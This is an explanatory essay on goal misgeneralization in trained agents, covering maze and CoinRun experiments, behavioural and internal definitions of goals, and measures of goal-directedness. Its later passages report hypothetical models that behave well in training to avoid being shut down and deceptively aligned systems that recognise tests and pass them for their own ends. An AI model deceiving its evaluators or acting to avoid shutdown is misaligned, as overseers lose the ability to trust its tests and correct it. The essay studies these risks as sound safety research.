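# Internal Goal Representations as Evidence for Goal Misgeneralization

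## Goal misgeneralization and the two ways of testing for it

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine-learning system that appeared to train well keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded and wanted. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated mouse to run through mazes to a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right corner. When they later placed the cheese at random, the mouse could still navigate unfamiliar mazes, but it went to the top-right corner and ignored the cheese.

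The agent learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Reaching the cheese earned +10 and ended the run. Training covered 100,000 mazes and 200 million time steps, too much variety for the agent to succeed by memorizing routes. The mazes come from Procgen, a suite of arcade-like games with program-generated levels. The original Procgen maze game puts the cheese at a random spot, but Langosco and colleagues changed it to always put the cheese in the corner.

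"Go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" require the same moves in all of those training mazes, so both goals earn the same reward. Which one the agent learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies of the network and training method to favour some solutions over others. The two goals lead to different behaviour only after a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the situations met in training and those met later. We can then distinguish the intended goal, here reaching the cheese, from the behavioural goal, which is whatever goal best accounts for what the agent does.

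The same group also trained a series of networks with the cheese placed anywhere within a square region at the top right, ranging from a single tile to 15 by 15. Mice trained with larger regions were better at reaching cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a stand-in for cheese unless the region was quite large. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, later studied the network trained with the 5-by-5 region. They tested it in mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner, and excluded mazes with the cheese in the training region. Over 5,239 runs, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. In the rest it usually went to the corner, and in a few it reached neither.

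CoinRun, another Procgen game, is a second example. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the coin was placed at random after training, the agent generally skipped it and ran to the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents learned to go for the coin far more reliably.

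### Wrong rewards and lost skills

An agent can also do the wrong thing because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which people watched a simulated claw through a camera and rewarded it for grabbing a ball. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the supervisors mistakenly rewarded it. In the maze, by contrast, the feedback was correct throughout, because the designers wanted the mouse to reach the cheese and rewarded it only for doing so.

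Langosco and colleagues point out that the score gives a practical way to tell the cases apart. The claw scores highly while doing something unwanted, whereas the corner-seeking mouse scores badly on the reward that trained it. This test requires knowing what training rewarded, which can be hard to establish with language models. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) discusses InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that was fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless but gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model may have learned to be informative and carried that over to questions its training had hardly covered. But OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the reward was at fault. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

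The other failure that resembles goal misgeneralization is a plain loss of competence. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that must visit coloured spheres in a certain order in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles. In training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which gave no reason to think it had a new goal. When they instead replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent misgeneralized its goal. It moved as skilfully as before but kept following the anti-expert and incurring penalties, even though it could observe its own past reward. This led to a worse result than the loss of competence did. An agent that stands still or wanders at random usually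 ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the anti-expert accumulated a large negative total.

The distinction also matters for fixing an agent. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts where actions lead and one that scores the predicted results. Improving the predictions should make the agent less clumsy, but if the scoring is wrong, it also helps the agent reach the wrong outcome more efficiently.

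### Inside the network

The program that moves the mouse is a policy, a function that takes in what the agent observes and returns what it does. Here the policy is a neural network with about 3.5 million weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. At each step the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the whole maze and returns a probability for each of five actions: moving up, down, left or right, and doing nothing.

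The network turns a picture of the maze into an action by computing intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. The network's weights are the same in every maze, but the activations depend on the picture and change when the mouse or the cheese moves. In an image-processing network, a layer's activations form grids called channels, each a rough map of the picture. Mini and colleagues concentrated on a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations. In channel 55, positive activations appear at the spot that corresponds to the cheese, and they move when the cheese moves.

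Researchers could find channel 55 by looking at plots, but plots usually don't reveal anything so clear. The common tool is then a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. To build a probe for the cheese's position, researchers would record the activations in many mazes, train the probe to predict the cheese's coordinates from them, and check its predictions on mazes left out of training. The probe only reads the activations, so it doesn't change what the network computes. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe probing as customary for large language models, whose billions of weights an engineer can't interpret by inspecting them directly.

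Resampling intervenes in the network's computation. The researcher runs the network on maze A but replaces some activations, such as those of channel 55, with the values the same network computed on maze B. The network then completes its computation with this mixture. If the replaced activations affect the mouse's choice only by marking the cheese's position, the replacement should not change that choice when the cheese is in the same position in both mazes, but should often change it when the positions differ.

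A steering vector is a difference between two sets of activations, which researchers add or subtract later to change behaviour. For the mouse, Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with the cheese in it and on the same maze without, with the mouse at its starting square both times, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. An activation of 3 with cheese and 2 without contributes a 1. While the mouse then moves about the maze, the activations *A* at the chosen layer become

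*A′ = A + α(C − N)*

where *C* and *N* are the recorded activations with and without cheese, and *α* sets the strength and direction of the push. Setting *α* to −1 subtracts the vector, which ought to weaken the pull of the cheese. Setting it to +1 ought to strengthen it.

### Moving the cheese and editing the number

Researchers can intervene on the agent's environment or on its network. An environment intervention is a deliberate change to the agent's surroundings, made to see how its behaviour responds. Moving the cheese is the obvious example, and it requires no access to the network. Another is removing an object from view. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, they made the coin invisible, and the agent trained with the coin at the far right earned almost the same reward as before. It had evidently collected coins only by running into them accidentally on its way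 to the end of the level. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Saying that the CoinRun agent ignores the coin is therefore a good approximation, but perhaps not exactly true.

An activation intervention changes values inside the network while it runs, without changing the weights or the surroundings. Resampling and steering vectors are both examples, but the simplest version edits one number. Mini and colleagues picked a place in the maze, set the activation of the corresponding cell in channel 55 to +5.5, and let the network finish its computation. The cheese stayed where it was and was still visible in the network's input. If the mouse then heads for the chosen place, the edit has retargeted it. This worked for many places, but not all.

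Moving the cheese and editing channel 55 test different claims. Moving the cheese changes the picture and alters activations throughout the network, so the cheese could influence the mouse's next step through any of several routes. If the mouse's path changes, at least one of those routes exists, but the test doesn't show which. Editing channel 55 tests a single candidate. If the mouse's behaviour follows the edited value while the picture stays the same, that value partly controls where the mouse goes.

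Unlike moving the cheese, forcing one activation to +5.5 may put the network in a state that no maze would produce. Mini and colleagues chose that value by trying various strengths on one maze, and they note that training never prepared the network to behave coherently with such vectors added to its activations. Odd behaviour after an edit could therefore reflect the edit as much as the goal.

### What a look inside could add

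Langosco and colleagues made the original diagnosis without any of this work. They moved the cheese and watched the mouse run to the corner. What could examining the network's internals add to this behavioural evidence?

Researchers can learn a lot about an agent's goals from its behaviour alone. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach objects of a given colour and shape, some on one object and some on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects it had not been trained to choose between, some with colours or shapes that were new to it, and counted which object it reached first. For each agent, they gave every object a score, fitted to three quarters of the pairs. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach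 first more often. The agents' preferences over such pairs were largely consistent, although training had not required this, and Brown and Young showed it without examining any activations. The pairs they predicted came from the same kind of maze as the pairs they fitted, so the result doesn't show how well the scores would predict behaviour in quite different surroundings.

Mini and colleagues worry that a system may look well aligned in every test people run and still competently pursue something else once it is in use. Tests with the cheese in the corner could not have shown which goal the mouse was pursuing, because in those mazes both goals lead to the same square. Mini and colleagues argue that someone who understood the goals inside the network could better predict its behaviour in untested situations. Their 5-by-5 mouse shows why this might help, because it goes to the cheese in most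 mazes and to the corner in many others, and neither "wants cheese" nor "wants the corner" describes it.

Researchers have given three answers to the question. According to the behavioural answer, looking inside the network may help to explain or predict the failure but is not part of the diagnosis. Accordingly, the definition that Shah and colleagues use does not require the network to represent a goal. According to the internal answer, the diagnosis is about an internal goal representation, which is a state inside the network that stands for an outcome and that the network uses to select actions leading to it. This is close to what Ngo and colleagues mean by "internally-represented goals". According to the sceptical answer, which Rajcic and Søgaard defend, neither behaviour nor activations can measure goal-directedness objectively, because attributing a goal to a system only means reporting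 how well some formal model of an agent fits it.

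## The view that goals are defined by behaviour under intervention

People attribute goals to chess programs, animals and one another without looking inside them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, in which we treat something as if it had beliefs and desires and predict that it will act rationally on them. On Dennett's account, the success of such predictions justifies the attribution. Researchers who define goal misgeneralization by behaviour apply the same standard to trained networks. By that standard, if "it is heading for the corner" predicts the mouse's route through hundreds of unfamiliar mazes, including mazes with the cheese elsewhere, then reaching the corner is the mouse's goal, whatever the network looks like inside.

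On this view, a goal is a pattern in how an agent would respond across many possible environments, including some that nobody has tried or built. Each intervention on the environment, such as moving the cheese, tests one part of that pattern.

### The definition clause by clause

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that covered any learning system, not just those trained by reinforcement learning. They define two terms to pick out the cases of misgeneralization that involve goals.

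A model is *capable* of a task in a given setting if people can tune it to do the task well there in much less time than it would take to learn the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording the model's instructions or training it further on a small amount of data. Shah and colleagues call this definition provisional and hope for a better one.

A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in a given setting if the model does the corresponding task well there without tuning, so a goal in this sense is a capability that the model already displays. Several goals can fit the same behaviour, as "cheese" and "corner" do in the training mazes. Shah and colleagues state that the model needs neither an internal representation of the goal nor a "desire" to pursue it.

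Goal misgeneralization then occurs when the model has the capabilities the intended goal requires in the test setting, but its behaviour there fits some other goal and not the intended one.

The capability clause rules out agents that couldn't have done what their designers wanted. If a mouse's camera could not detect cheese, the mouse might still run to the corner every time, but quick tuning could not teach it to go straight to the cheese, so its failure would be one of capability. The requirement that the agent pursue some other goal rules out agents that do nothing coherent. Taken literally, this requirement would be too easy to meet, because even an agent stuck against a wall succeeds at the task of staying where it is. When choosing their examples, Shah and colleagues therefore looked for a non-trivial task on which the model scored close to the best possible.

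One of those examples involves Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers gave it ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as *j + o − 6* after asking the user for the two unknown values. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user responded. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. That description fits Gopher's behaviour on expressions with no unknowns, and it would fit equally well if Gopher had no internal representation of that goal.

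The definition also makes goals relative to a setting. In another example, an agent moves around a grid collecting apples for reward while monsters chase it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy the monsters. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on runs of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. In runs of 200 steps, this agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It did not ignore apples entirely, so its behaviour fell between "always prefer shields" and the intended "prefer shields while there are monsters". An agent trained on runs of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained on runs of 200.

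Shah and colleagues say that a model has no unique "revealed objective", because its goals depend on the setting. This makes it less puzzling that the mouse trained with cheese in a 5-by-5 region sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Its goal can be the cheese in one set of mazes and the corner in another.

### A behavioural test that changes the model

To apply the capability clause, researchers may have to tune a model to find out whether it can do the intended task. Tuning changes the model's weights, so the behavioural view allows researchers to intervene on the model itself as well as on its environment.

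Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a toy program that books flights for a user named Alice. The program ranks flights by cost, number of stops and whether they fly at night, with one weight for each. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. The program searches for weights that explain her past choices and happens to find 1, −5 and 2, which explain those choices equally well. When it is offered new flights, it picks an expensive one at night.

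Shah and colleagues call the question of what counts as quick tuning "thorny", but to decide what this program is capable of, they let someone set its three weights by hand. The program is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, which it would do with the weights at 1, 0 and 0. It is also capable of the intended task, since someone could enter Alice's true weights. No weights would make it choose the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature that records them.

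The test is still behavioural because it depends only on how the model performs after tuning, and doesn't require finding the part of the network responsible. If setting weights by hand counts as tuning, the edits to channel 55 that sent the mouse to chosen places might also be evidence about its capabilities, although they changed activations, not weights.

### Agents and devices

Shah and colleagues leave open the question of when a goal describes a system better than a list of its reactions. Langosco and colleagues answer it with probabilities, using a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). In that paper, a device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent is something we describe by what it is trying to achieve. Any system can fit both descriptions, and the method compares how well each accounts for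 the system's behaviour.

A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a clearer case. It plays at a high level without searching through future moves. Describing it as a device would require listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. Orseau and colleagues conclude that there can be strong reason to describe a purely reactive system in terms of goals. If they are right, a network's lack of internal planning isn't evidence against its having a goal.

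To make the comparison, they take a trajectory *τ*, which is a record of what the system observed and did. For each candidate goal *R*, they calculate how likely an agent pursuing *R* would be to produce *τ*, and then average over the goals, weighting each by its prior probability. They do the same for the candidate devices *d*:

*P(τ | agent) = Σ P(R) · P(τ | R)*

*P(τ | device) = Σ P(d) · P(τ | d)*

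These averages are called the agent mixture and the device mixture. Under Definition 2.1 in Langosco and colleagues, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the test environment and the agent mixture is higher than the device mixture, on average, over its trajectories there. The same calculation gives the most likely behavioural goal, because the probability of each *R* given *τ* is proportional to *P(R) · P(τ | R)*.

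Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with walls. They wrote rules to generate four kinds of path, each from a random starting square. The first kind was the shortest route to a goal in its usual place, and the second was the shortest route to a goal that moved each time. The third imitated goal misgeneralization by taking the shortest route to the old place after the goal had moved. The fourth imitated a lost skill by having the system wander at random and, if it crossed a route it had "memorized", follow that route to the end.

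The method gave the wandering paths a probability of about 0.07 of coming from an agent, and gave every other kind of path 0.9999. Paths that correctly followed the moving goal scored as high as those that went to the wrong place, so only the low reward identifies the misgeneralization. The paths were produced by rules rather than trained networks, so the result shows that the formula can separate clear-cut cases. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

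### Ten choices in a maze

In an invented example of the comparison, a mouse makes ten choices at decision squares. At each one, a corner-seeker turns towards the corner with probability 0.9, a cheese-seeker with probability 0.1, and a device, which here tosses a coin, with probability 0.5. The two goals have equal priors.

Suppose the mouse turns towards the corner eight times out of ten. A corner-seeker would produce that particular sequence with probability 0.9⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.0043, and a cheese-seeker with probability about 0.000000008. The agent mixture averages the two, which gives about 0.0022. The coin-tossing device produces any given sequence with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, so the agent mixture fits this sequence better.

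| Turns towards the corner, out of ten | Agent mixture | Device | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.00098 | agent |
| 8 | 0.0022 | 0.00098 | agent |
| 7 | 0.00024 | 0.00098 | device |
| 5 | 0.000006 | 0.00098 | device |

With eight corner turns in ten choices, the agent mixture is only a little over twice as likely as the device, which is weak evidence that the mouse has a goal. But if the mouse is an agent, the same choices make the odds more than 500,000 to 1 that it is seeking the corner rather than the cheese.

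With five corner turns, the device is favoured by a factor of about 165. This could be a serious mistake. The mouse may have gone to the cheese in the five mazes where it was close and to the corner in the five where the cheese was far. This pattern isn't random, but neither "cheese" nor "corner" predicts it. If we add "the cheese when it is close, otherwise the corner" as a third goal, which the mouse follows with probability 0.9 at each choice, and give all three goals equal priors, the agent mixture rises to about 0.12, far above the device.

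Orseau and colleagues met the same problem with a simulated object that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. They scored each explanation by the negative logarithm of its probability, so a lower score means a better fit. The device mixture scored 64.5, and agents with one fixed goal scored 92.1. When the researchers allowed an agent to change its goal occasionally, the agents' score fell to 30.3. Langosco and colleagues left this allowance out of their check, which was harmless because none of their scripted agents changed goals.

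Behaviour can identify a goal only when someone has first narrowed down the plausible goals, so we can't avoid the problem by admitting every conceivable one. For ten mazes, there are 1,024 possible rules about whether the mouse seeks the cheese or the corner in each maze. If all the rules have equal priors, the agent mixture assigns a probability of exactly 0.5¹⁰ to whatever the mouse does, the same as the coin-tossing device. Some rule always fits the record perfectly, but others fit it badly enough to cancel the advantage.

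### How much a goal helps to predict

Comparing mixtures shows whether an agent or a device explains behaviour better. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how much a particular goal helps predict what a policy does. They express the goal as a utility function *U*, which scores each outcome, and call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

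They first need to know what pursuit of *U* would look like in an agent that isn't perfect. For each level of success, they take the policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible, so that they assume nothing more about the agent. In a step-by-step decision problem, these policies form a family controlled by a single number, *β*. At *β* = 0, the policy chooses at random. As *β* grows, it chooses the best action more and more reliably, and with a negative *β* it favours the worst. The measure is then

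*MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]*

where *π* is the policy under study, *s* the situation it faces, *a* the action it takes and *n* the number of available actions. The sum runs over its decisions, and *E* is the average over the situations and actions that *π* itself produces. The formula picks the member of the family that best predicts the policy and subtracts the score of a uniform guess.

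MacDermott and colleagues illustrate MEG with a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is that the mouse will approach the cheese with probability 0.8, which gives an average log score of −0.50. A uniform guess gives −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always approached the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the highest value possible for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that moved at random would have a MEG of zero, as would any mouse measured against an outcome it couldn't influence.

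MEG depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the rewarded area from one square to four and measured the best policy for each version. The policy's MEG for the true reward fell as the area grew, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal. However, the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy. The policy always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a narrower goal than the true reward explained its behaviour better.

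In the training mazes, the mouse's MEG is the same for cheese and corner, so MEG can only distinguish the two goals in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures how well a goal predicts a policy's behaviour in the situations the policy encounters, and that it can change after a distribution shift. They suggest that changes in behaviour under intervention could distinguish true goals from those that merely correlate with them.

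Even at decision squares, MEG counts consistent avoidance as goal-directed. A mouse that turns towards the corner nine times in ten has a MEG of about 0.37 for the corner. It has the same score for the cheese, because "avoids the cheese" predicts its choices just as well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that making the score negative when a policy does worse than chance would easily fix this. The mouse would then score about −0.37 for the cheese.

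A harder problem is choosing which outcomes to measure. If a policy is pursuing something that nobody thought to include, its MEG may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none. When the measured outcomes are the policy's own actions, any policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. The researchers think methods that examine a network's workings may one day help identify the right outcomes, but in 2024 they considered behavioural methods more practical.

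### Unwilling or unable

An agent may miss a goal because it isn't pursuing it or because it isn't good enough to reach it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this as a problem for behavioural tests, which often compare an agent with the best possible policy. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a different comparison. They compare the agent with the best that it could do itself:

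*GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within its capabilities − random performance)*

A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give 15 cm on average, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds 17 cm. Its score is 2/3, even if a more capable model could have built 19 cm.

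The hard part is finding out what the model could have done, so Everitt and colleagues break a task into smaller ones and test the model on each. In the tower task, the model had three to five blocks and could measure each one as often as it liked, with random error every time. In a separate test, the researchers asked the same model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The simulated towers show what the model could achieve if it measured as carefully in the full task as in the separate one.

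The models usually did not make full use of their abilities. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't, and built a worse tower than it could have. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved the results, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed. A larger task also gives a model more text to keep track of, but this did not explain the drop.

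For goal misgeneralization, this comparison serves much the same purpose as Shah and colleagues' capability clause. If a model can do something and doesn't, its failure is better evidence about what it is pursuing than about its skill. But the comparison relies on the small tasks needing less motivation than the large one. A model that was careless in both would seem less able and more goal-directed than it is.

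The score also doesn't show what the model pursues instead, because Everitt and colleagues tested only how far models pursued the goal they were given. They note that earlier training may have taught the models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, which would work against careful measurement. A low score could therefore come from a competing goal or from no goal in particular, and it would take further tests to tell which.

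### The coin, the wall and the right-hand side

Langosco and colleagues ran such a test on their CoinRun agent. In training, the coin had always been at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent that had learned either "move right" or "go to the wall" would skip a coin placed elsewhere. To distinguish between these two goals, the researchers made the end wall permeable. An agent seeking the wall should have stopped there, or come back after passing through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, still moving right.

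The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation and so helps to train the actor. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. When the agent ran through the permeable wall, the estimate typically peaked just before the agent reached it. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have concluded that it was the wall and predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly.

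This supports the behavioural view, because the critic's estimates looked most like a record of what the agent valued but were a poor guide to what it did. It doesn't refute the internal view, because the critic doesn't choose the moves, so its estimates are not an internal goal representation.

Langosco and colleagues used the same approach to separate colour from shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those where the red line lay on the way to the gem, though it occasionally got stuck. It had evidently learned to pursue yellow things more than lines.

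In another experiment, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of a run trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. This behaviour is hard to explain if the agent's only goal was to open chests.

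### Defining a goal and finding one

These experiments show that behaviour is good evidence of a system's goals, which someone who believes in internal goals can accept. They don't show that a goal consists of behaviour. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, has argued for this stronger claim. He reasoned that people want to know whether a system is goal-directed because they want to know how safe and useful it will be, and both depend on what it does. If one system looked up each response in an enormous table and another deliberated, but they behaved identically in every possible environment, they would be equally safe and useful, so we should call them equally goal-directed.

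Shimi defined goal-directedness by behaviour alone, but he held that computing it in practice depends on a system's internal structure. Nobody can observe a system in every possible environment, but researchers may be able to tell from its code or network how it would behave in environments that nobody has tried. In the maze, an activation that marks the corner could help researchers predict where the mouse will go, but whether the corner is the mouse's goal depends only on where the mouse would go.

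The argument has a gap, because a property can help predict behaviour without consisting of that behaviour. Anger makes a person more likely to throw a punch, but people can be angry without punching anyone, and can pretend to be angry. Goals might likewise be causes of behaviour, in which case the interest in safety would be a reason to look for those causes as well as their effects.

In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi called his earlier writing on the subject confused and defended a more modest position. He rejected behaviourism, which he described as the view that mental constructs are unnecessary and so don't exist. He noted that Dennett, unlike behaviourists, does ascribe beliefs and desires, based on behaviour and circumstances. He repeated that checking whether a system is goal-directed probably requires knowing its structure, and added that its training data, learning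 algorithm and inductive biases may also help show what it could reasonably believe.

He still claimed that researchers need a clearer account of the range of behaviour that goal-directed systems show. Even people who prefer a structural definition would need this account, he argued, because any such structure must make a system behave in certain ways. He said that if that range proved impossible or impractical to describe precisely, researchers should turn to other approaches.

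A reader then asked how behaviour could reveal a goal-directed system's goal if the system can deceive observers by temporarily imitating any behaviour. Shimi replied that the system would eventually have to act on its goal to achieve it, but he wasn't sure that anyone could detect the deception.

Shah and colleagues describe two hypothetical models that behave identically throughout training. One does what its designers intended. The other has a different goal but behaves well because it knows that people may shut it down if it doesn't. The behavioural view can still distinguish the two, because they would act differently if the risk of shutdown disappeared. But researchers may be unable to create that situation, or to convince the model that they have. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend examining the computation inside models, so that developers can select models that produce good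 outputs for good reasons. They also warn that training may then produce a model that deceives developers even when they use these methods.

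## The view that the learned goal is an internal state

On the internal view, a network's goal is something inside it, and behaviour is only evidence of that goal, as a fever is evidence of an infection. Someone who holds the behavioural view can also look inside a network, but does so to predict what it will do. A mouse that runs to the corner has misgeneralized its goal, on the internal view, only if something in its network represents the corner and steers the mouse there. People who hold this view disagree about what that something has to be.

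### Three definitions of an inner goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the strictest definition. It distinguishes what training optimized a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. In the paper's sense, a system is an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. The person who designed a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle was an optimizer, but the cap isn't one because it runs no search.

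Training is an optimizer too, because it searches through possible weights for those that perform better. If it produces a network that runs a search of its own, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a *mesa-optimizer*. The network's *mesa-objective* is the criterion by which it chooses among its options. This is whatever criterion training happened to find that worked well in the training environment, not one that programmers wrote. Once training is over, the reward no longer affects the network's behavior, so Hubinger and colleagues expect the network to keep pursuing its mesa-objective after a distribution shift, even where doing so no longer earns reward.

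TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning system, is an example of what such a network could look like. It evaluates actions by searching ahead through a tree of predicted situations. Its designers built the search in, but Hubinger and colleagues think training might produce something similar by itself.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" contrasts the mesa-objective with the "behavioral objective", the objective that a perfect method of inferring goals from behaviour would recover. Arguably everything has a behavioral objective, even a brick, since we can always invent one that awards 1 for doing exactly what the brick does and 0 for anything else. But a brick has no mesa-objective, and neither does a network that has learned many rules, such as "turn right at this kind of junction", because neither compares alternatives.

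*High-level interpretability*, a research agenda for detecting an AI system's objectives, drops the requirement that the system use search. It defines an "internal objective" as the criterion that an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to pick actions leading to its target outcome. The mechanism can be a search, a set of rules of thumb or a mixture. Examples of internal objectives include the function that a chess engine uses to evaluate positions and the number inside a thermostat that represents the ideal temperature, although the thermostat only uses this number to decide whether to turn the heating on.

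*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* requires a goal-directed system to have an explicitly represented goal and an explicit process that optimizes for it. The goal's representation should be fairly compact, and the process should be able to achieve the goal in a broad range of environments. This definition is close to Hubinger and colleagues', but it treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree.

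The same network can meet some of the three definitions and not others. Mini and colleagues could send their mouse to many places by raising one activation in channel 55. Suppose the network turns that activation into a move by fixed rules, without comparing routes. It would have no mesa-objective, and at most a represented goal with no process that optimizes it. But it could still have an internal objective in the sense that a thermostat has one, and an internal goal representation, which only has to stand for an outcome and help select the actions that lead to it.

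Hubinger and colleagues admit that they don't know whether search is necessary, or even sufficient, for a system to pursue a coherent objective. This is a serious weakness in a definition of goal misgeneralization that requires search. A mouse that reached the corner by rules alone would miss the cheese just as often as one that searched for a route, and its designers would have the same reason to worry.

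The looser definition creates a different problem by making inner goals harder to recognize. *High-level interpretability* looks for information that tracks something in the agent's surroundings and that the agent uses to select actions. It tests this idea on three networks with the same architecture as the maze mouse's. Langosco and colleagues had trained one with the cheese in a 15-by-15 region and another with the cheese always in the corner. The third had random weights. The paper uses about 1,500 maze images to train probes to find the cheese from each network's activations.

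In the middle and later layers, the probes located the cheese better in the first network, which usually goes to the cheese, than in the other two. They also found the mouse's position there, but were much worse at locating a red gem that was irrelevant to the network's task. This fits the prediction that a network carries forward the information it needs to choose its moves. The method could not detect the goal of going to the top-right corner, the standard example of goal misgeneralization, because all the networks tracked that location. It also could not distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it, or an objective from other information that the network uses to choose its actions, such as the layout of the maze.

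### The argument from untested situations

The main argument for looking inside an agent is that tests cover only a few of the situations it may meet, and several goals fit its behaviour in those tests. These goals lead to different behaviour in untested situations, and an internal state could show which goal the agent has.

The example of the cheese that was always in the corner illustrates the middle two premises. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to reach red things.

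The mouse can have the same problem even when the cheese moves around in training. Suppose the cheese is always somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. Policy A goes to the cheese wherever it is. Policy B goes to the cheese if it is in that region, and otherwise goes to the top-right corner. The two policies make the same moves in every training maze, so finding out which one the mouse learned requires testing it with the cheese outside that region, and even a single maze with the cheese at the bottom right would provide evidence.

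The example makes the first three premises easy to accept, but the fourth needs more support. In the training mazes, a network that follows policy B might represent the cheese's position and steer by it, just as a network that follows policy A does. The part of the network that sends the mouse to the corner could remain inactive until the cheese is somewhere else. A probe trained on those mazes would find the cheese's position in both networks, and researchers might conclude that both mice seek cheese. To tell the networks apart by their internals, researchers would have to work out what each network would compute in mazes it has never seen.

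In the cases so far, situations went untested only because nobody thought to include them. A harder case is a system that recognizes tests and behaves well in them for its own ends, like the model Shah and colleagues imagine, which does so to avoid being shut down. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system deceptively aligned. More tests of the same kind would make it look safer without making it safer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that very few sciences have this problem, because the things they study usually aren't trying to mislead anyone.

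### What an observer could learn by choosing the environments

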